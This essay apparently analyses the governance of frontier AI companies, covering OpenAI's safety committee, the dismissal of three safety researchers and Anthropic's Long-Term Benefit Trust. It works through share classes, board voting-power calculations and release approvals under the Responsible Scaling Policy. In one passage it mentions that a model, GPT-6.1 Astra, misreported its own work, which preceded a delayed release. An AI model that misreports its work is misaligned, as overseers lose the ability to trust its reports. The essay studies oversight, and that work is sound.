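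OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026. They wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, saying they had worked within the company's norms and feared that their dismissal would make former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. They asked OpenAI to let outside auditors work inside the company, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring and set clear rules for contact with outside safety organisations.

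The letter gives only the researchers' side, so it does not show whether OpenAI had good reason to dismiss them. Even a justified dismissal can discourage other employees from talking if they do not know which rule their colleagues broke. The letter also says Balesni had discussed work on monitoring with board members, so at least some directors had heard from safety researchers directly.

Outside assessors may give the committee another source of evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, were beginning to examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. This is close to what the three researchers had asked for. The assessors would help the committee most if they could report to it directly, including on questions that managers had not asked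 them to study.

### Telling an empty veto from a feared one

Like New Haven's citizens' commission, a committee that rarely halts anything may be powerless, or it may have influence because managers anticipate its objections. If it is powerless, its members may lack the information to object, or the directors among them who also serve the company may be unwilling to. Managers may also listen only when a delay would do them little harm.

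Kolter's testimony shows that the committee sometimes acts, but it may do so only when managers don't mind. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't settle whether the committee constrains them. Managers may have known that the committee would ask about a model that misreported its own work, or they may have listened to their researchers without considering the committee.

A long record would help outsiders judge whether a committee has power, because even managers who fear it will sometimes misjudge what it will accept. Suppose this happens on one release in twenty and the committee overrules them each time. The chance of no clash is then 77 per cent over five releases but only 36 per cent over twenty. A powerless committee would never overrule anybody, so twenty releases without a clash would nearly triple the odds that the committee is powerless, while five would raise them by less than a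 third. Outsiders cannot yet make this calculation for OpenAI because they do not know whether either of the two formal requests meant overruling anybody.

Documents from before a decision would be more useful than the decision itself. If managers still planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and dropped that plan after someone warned that the committee would refuse, that would be strong evidence that they acted in anticipation of a refusal. If the plan changed before anyone mentioned the committee, the researchers' own findings would be the better explanation. Successive drafts of a safeguards report could show the same kind of anticipation on a smaller scale, especially if staff added a protection shortly before a briefing and gave the committee as their reason.

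Managers who anticipate the committee's decisions should become more careful when a stricter member such as Christiano joins. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra less than three weeks after Christiano's statement, but there were also new incidents, a training pause and political pressure in those weeks, so the timing alone is weak evidence of this effect. It would be better to compare how managers handle decisions that never go to the committee. Fear of a refusal would be a likely cause if managers became more careful only with the models the committee reviews, but the incidents would be just as good an explanation if they became equally careful with everything.

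The clearest evidence of the committee's power would be a case where it refused a release that managers wanted and the company then abandoned or changed the release at considerable cost. The memorandum requires the company to report publicly at least once a year on progress towards its mission, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to include when and how the committee has used its authority. For the two delays, the company would only need to publish the managers' intended release dates, the committee's requests and what it changed before each model came out.

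## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: appointing a majority without running the agenda

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but it depends on managers for most of its information. By contrast, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors but normally has no vote on whether to release a model.

Like OpenAI's business, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the trust as the main innovation Anthropic added to this legal form. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust has five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The arrangement is meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company.

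### Who elects the directors

Anthropic became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026. It has five classes of shares with very different votes, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

| Class | Main holders | What they vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes |
| F | The seven founders, through one company | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
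| T | The trust | Electing and removing four directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters |
| N | Strategic business partners | Almost nothing |

General matters include the election of the other three directors. A majority of the founders decides how to cast the Class F vote, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Each founder also has about 1.6 per cent of the votes through ordinary shares, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports, which brings the founders' total to about 61 per cent. But the Class F share alone is enough to win any simple majority, so everyone else's shares have a power index of zero on those questions.

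The one exception is that if the founders cannot agree, the Class F share votes in proportion to all the other shares, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Seven founders cannot tie on a yes-or-no question if they all vote, but if one left, the remaining six could, and the other shareholders could then decide the matter.

The first draft of the prospectus had no founder share. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cited sources who described the plan as a way to insulate the founders from outside shareholders. The trust kept its four seats, so the founders gained power on the board mainly at the expense of other investors.

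### Four votes out of seven

If the trust's four directors always vote together, they decide every question that needs a simple majority, and the other three have no voting power. If all seven vote independently, they have equal voting power, with a Penrose-Banzhaf index of 5/16 each, because a director's vote changes the outcome only when the other six split three to three.

If the other three directors vote together and the four appointed by the trust do not, the three have the advantage, because they lose only when all four oppose them.

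A vacancy makes an even bigger difference. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reported on 7 October that one of the trust's four seats was empty. The certificate of incorporation then in force let the chief executive break ties, which on a board of six is equivalent to having two votes out of seven.

| Board | How directors vote | Index of the trust's directors | Index of the others |
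|---|---|---|---|
| Seven directors | All independently | 5/16 each | 5/16 each |
| Seven directors | The trust's four together | 1 as a group | 0 |
| Seven directors | The other three together | 1/8 each | 7/8 as a group |
| One trust seat empty | All independently | 1/4 each | 5/8 for the chief executive, 1/4 each for the other two |
| One trust seat empty | The other three together | 0 | 1 as a group |

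How the directors vote is not public, but the three whom the trust did not appoint have more obvious reasons to vote together. In October they were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors with preferred shares had elected. Since the flotation, the founders have controlled the elections for all three seats. The trust's directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. They have less in common, apart from being appointed by the trust.

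The trust can remove the directors it appoints, which gives them a reason to listen to the trustees. Suppose the trustees oppose a release, each of their four directors independently has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing with them, and the other three directors back the chief executive. A majority against the release needs all four, so the chance of one is 41 per cent. If the threat of removal raised each director's chance of agreeing to 95 per cent, the chance of a majority would rise to 81 per cent. If one of the trust's seats were empty and the chief executive broke ties, the chance of blocking the release would be zero, because the trust's three remaining directors could at most tie the vote.

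### How the trust has used its right

*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* quotes a 2023 announcement in which Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. The trust's right to elect directors grew in stages, tied to dates and to the amount of money the company raised. By October 2026 the trust had the right to fill four seats but had filled only three, so it did not yet have the majority it was entitled to. The vacancy mattered because important decisions did not have to wait until it was filled, though the trustees may just have been looking for a suitable person.

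The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. If the five trustees can act by simple majority, three of them can choose most of the board. The first trustees included Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Neil Buddy Shah, a global health leader who now chairs the trust. According to Anthropic, when the lawyer Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined, Shah said the trust needed people who understood geopolitical competition.

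These choices give some support to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's criticism, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, his close reading of the prospectus, that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". None of the three directors in October was best known for work on AI safety, so they may depend on other people's reading of test results, as two of OpenAI's directors did. But the head of a drug company knows a good deal about products that need approval before sale.

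Directors appointed by the trustees can also have a financial interest that the trustees may not have. Hastings held 9,410 shares through stock awards, and a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the initial public offering, according to Financial Express. Money in such a fund goes to charity, so the purchase would not make Hastings richer, but he might still care how the investment performs.

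The trust is not publicly known to have removed a director. The trustees may never have needed to, or they may have been reluctant to use such a drastic power over a single disagreement.

### Who can change the arrangement

According to loops, converting the trust's Class T share into an ordinary share required the consent of the trust and of supermajorities of several classes of shareholders. This requirement protected the trust from the founders' 50.1 per cent. But loops also assumed that the trust agreement, which was not public, let a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

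Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. If the founders need those votes to overrule the trust, employees could stop them by refusing their support. The employees would be using a formal vote, which the employees who helped bring Sam Altman back to OpenAI did not have.

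The founders' extra votes have no fixed end date but expire once most of the founders have left. The board will then divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* This makes a hostile takeover harder, because a buyer cannot replace all the directors at one election. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on.

### Who approves a release

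The trust's control of board seats gives it only indirect influence over releases. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers Anthropic's released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Staff experts write it, and colleagues check it for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plans can go ahead.

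The board and the trust receive the decision, the report and the internal criticism only after those two people have approved the decision. They can object, but by then the company has already decided.

Anthropic can release a model before the next Risk Report. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant releases, and if a new model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases the model. The trust might therefore see the first full Risk Report on a model several months after customers start using the model. The trust gets regular briefings on training, tests and safeguards, so it could learn of risks earlier, but the policy doesn't require a briefing before each release.

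The trust does have a veto over one kind of decision. Anthropic may argue that a model is acceptable because other companies' models already pose similar risks. If this argument "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report before the company can proceed. In ordinary cases, the company can proceed without a response from the trust.

The policy leaves questions of interpretation, including whether the argument plays a major role, to the Responsible Scaling Officer. A report that relies only "partly" on the comparison must include an analysis of competitors but doesn't need the trust's approval. Managers who feared a refusal could therefore give the comparison less weight in the report. Outsiders could look for this by checking whether a published report would still justify the company's decision without its passages on competitors.

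The trust can also request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic added these rights in April 2026, along with the requirement for regular briefings (Anthropic, 2026). Outside reviews let the trust check what managers tell it. But the reviewers may receive the report up to a week after the board and the trust do, and they have 30 days to comment, so their findings may come too late to affect a release.

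The trust's rights under the scaling policy are less secure than its right to appoint directors. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board must consult the trust before approving them but does not need its consent, so the trust would have to rely on its directors to protect its veto. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed it to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* counted the roles of the board and the trust among the most important commitments in the new version, but argued that everything depended on trusting the company because it could change the text at any time.

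In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had extra safeguards against dangerous requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners. The decision thus covered how to release the model as well as whether to release it, and whoever designed the two forms shaped the outcome before anyone approved it. InstantWiki's *The Claude Fable*, a machine-generated summary, attributes the final decision on risk to the Responsible Scaling Officer. That is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the policy.

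### Whether appointments are enough

Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, called the structure "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen". But he told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that decisions about dangerous models go to the board. The scaling policy contains no such requirement for most cases. The board could presumably still demand a say, since directors can normally instruct or replace a chief executive, but it would first have to know about the release and put it on the agenda.

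Daniela Amodei chairs the board, and chairs usually have considerable influence over the agenda. She also sits on the committee that handles nominations and governance. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires independent directors for that work but exempts companies controlled by a single shareholder or group. According to KSL, Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. On that reading, a trust meant to strengthen outside control has helped an insider join the committee. The Legal 500 instead links the exemption to the founders' share.

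The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, both appointed by the trust. They could ask to see test results before a release even though the scaling policy doesn't require it. Whether they do so is not public.

Frazier also described the choice of trustees as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, which he said might preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trust's independence. It could do both, because people who share the founders' aims would probably resist investors who wanted to abandon those aims, but might find it harder to tell the founders that they were releasing a model too soon.

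The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objects that public shareholders have no voice and must trust the seven founders. In its prospectus, the company answers that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Weak shareholders may be good for safety, since many investors would prefer faster releases. But limiting shareholders' power doesn't protect the public from managers' mistakes. That protection depends much more on the trust and its directors.

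On 30 November, eleven days after the flotation, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause shows that the company was willing to delay products soon after selling shares to the public, but it is weaker evidence of the trust's influence, because the scaling policy lets managers pause whenever they think it appropriate. As with OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, we would need documents from before the decision to know who prompted it. The decision to end the pause may reveal more, especially if managers want to resume because competitors have not stopped. They will need the trust's approval if that argument plays a major role in their Risk Report.
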